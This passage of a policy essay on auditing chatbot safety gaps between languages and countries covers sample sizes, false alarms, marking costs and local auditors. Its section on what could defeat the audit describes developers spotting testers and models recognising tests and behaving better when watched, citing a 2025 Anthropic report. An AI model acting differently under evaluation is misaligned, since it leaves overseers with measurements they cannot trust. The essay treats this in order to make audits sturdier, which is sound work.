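| 2% | 3% | About 3,820 |

The first row uses the rates for GPT-4o Mini in English and Yoruba. A tester could find a gap that large in an afternoon. Smaller gaps take a proper audit to find, but they still matter. If a million people in Luanda each made one risky request a year, a rate of 4 percent instead of 2 would mean 20,000 more unsafe answers.

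The formula treats the two sets of requests as unrelated. Sending the same requests from both cities can reduce the number needed, because some requests are likely to get unsafe answers in either city. If 1.5 percent of requests get unsafe answers in both cities, 0.5 percent only in Lisbon and 2.5 percent only in Luanda, the overall rates are still 2 and 4 percent, but about 590 matched requests would be enough.

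An auditor who sends 114 requests ten times each learns less than one who sends 1,140 different requests, because answers to the same request tend to be similar. If the correlation between those answers were 0.5, the auditor would need about 6,270 answers from each city to learn as much, still repeating each request ten times.

More comparisons also mean more false alarms. If an auditor made 20 independent comparisons and every pair was truly equal, the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference would be 64 percent. A stricter significance level of 0.25 percent for each comparison would lower this to about 5 percent, but would raise the number of requests needed per group from 1,140 to about 2,170.

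A developer should not present the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof that two rates are equal. If 23 of 1,140 answers were unsafe in each city, both rates would be about 2 percent, but the true rate in Luanda could still plausibly be a little over one percentage point higher than in Lisbon. The auditor should report the range of gaps consistent with the results and decide in advance how large a gap would be unacceptable.

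A large company could manage this work. The audit's four comparisons involve six groups of accounts, because two groups are used in more than one comparison. With 1,140 requests per group, there would be 6,840 answers to mark. At three minutes per answer, marking would take 342 hours, or 684 hours if two people marked each answer. Separate results for suicide, sexual images and fraud, each with the same precision, would triple the work.

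### What could defeat the audit

A developer might recognize the testers and treat them better than ordinary users. Volkswagen, for example, equipped its diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers helped expose the fraud by measuring emissions on the road. An AI auditor could make its tests resemble ordinary use by recruiting local volunteers with established accounts and spreading the requests over several weeks.

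A model may also recognize a test without help from its developer. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was being tested. If a model behaves better during tests, the measured rates will be too low in every country. The comparison between countries will also be wrong if artificial requests are more obvious in one language than another. Using real messages, with their writers' permission and identifying details removed, would make both problems less likely.

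Secret testing can conflict with a developer's terms of use, since it may require test accounts and requests for dangerous material. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to protect researchers who test models in good faith, as many already protect people who look for security flaws. Auditors would also have to avoid causing harm. A convincing test message about suicide could occupy a human reviewer whom a real user needs, so the developer's crisis team might need to know the names of some test accounts, even if the rest of the company does not.

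A passing result can go out of date within a day if the developer releases a new model or changes a filter, whether or not it means to weaken protection in one country. Auditors could repeat a smaller test on unannounced dates and run the full one after a major change. Desai describes a new service for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. A developer could still switch off a filter after one test and leave it off for nearly three months. An automatic log that the developer cannot edit would make this much riskier, because the auditor would see the change at the next visit.

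Auditors may also be reluctant to criticize a company that pays them. An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, suggests how to reduce this problem. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of the factories studied, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

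AI companies could pay into a similar fund, with someone else choosing the auditors, whereas the White House Accord leaves that choice to the companies. The comparison with Gujarat is imperfect because a pollution reading is easier to check than a judgment about a chatbot's answer, and because Gujarat had a regulator that could punish polluters. Without such a regulator, an honest report might embarrass a developer without changing anything. Publishing the results by country would at least show customers, journalists and foreign governments where to press for improvement.

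### Who could audit in poorer countries

A developer's usual auditor in San Francisco or London is unlikely to employ people who can judge a crisis conversation in Hausa or Swahili. Most government testing capacity is also in richer countries. Kenya was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes when it began work in November 2024. Even the network's joint test relied on a single native speaker for Telugu, which more than 80 million people speak.

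Finding qualified markers would be a bigger obstacle to the audit than the total amount of work. Comparing one language with English would produce 2,280 answers, 1,140 in each language. If two markers each spent three minutes on every answer, they would need 228 hours between them. Fifty languages would take 11,400 hours, or about as much as six people work in a year. But six people could not do it, because the audit needs two competent speakers of each language, and many answers need a nurse, lawyer or child-protection worker to judge them. An auditor would have to find, train and check perhaps a hundred part-time markers.

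Some of the people these audits would need are already doing similar work. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, developed a set of tests called Samiksha with Indian community health workers, who know which words patients use and how long an answer they want. The Asia Group reports that Anthropic is developing locally relevant tests with three Indian organizations, and that 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere have launched a network to study AI safety in developing countries. These groups could supply markers and write realistic requests, but those that depend on developers for money would face the same conflict of interest as any other paid auditor.

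Local groups would also need access to the configuration records, which only the developer can grant. Some caution is reasonable, because the records could help criminals evade a filter, and a repressive government might use them to demand more censorship or identify political users. The developer could let an independent local auditor inspect the relevant settings without copying them or seeing users' conversations. It would be much harder to justify giving this access to an auditor in California while refusing it to a qualified university team in Nairobi, whose members know the language and may use the product themselves.
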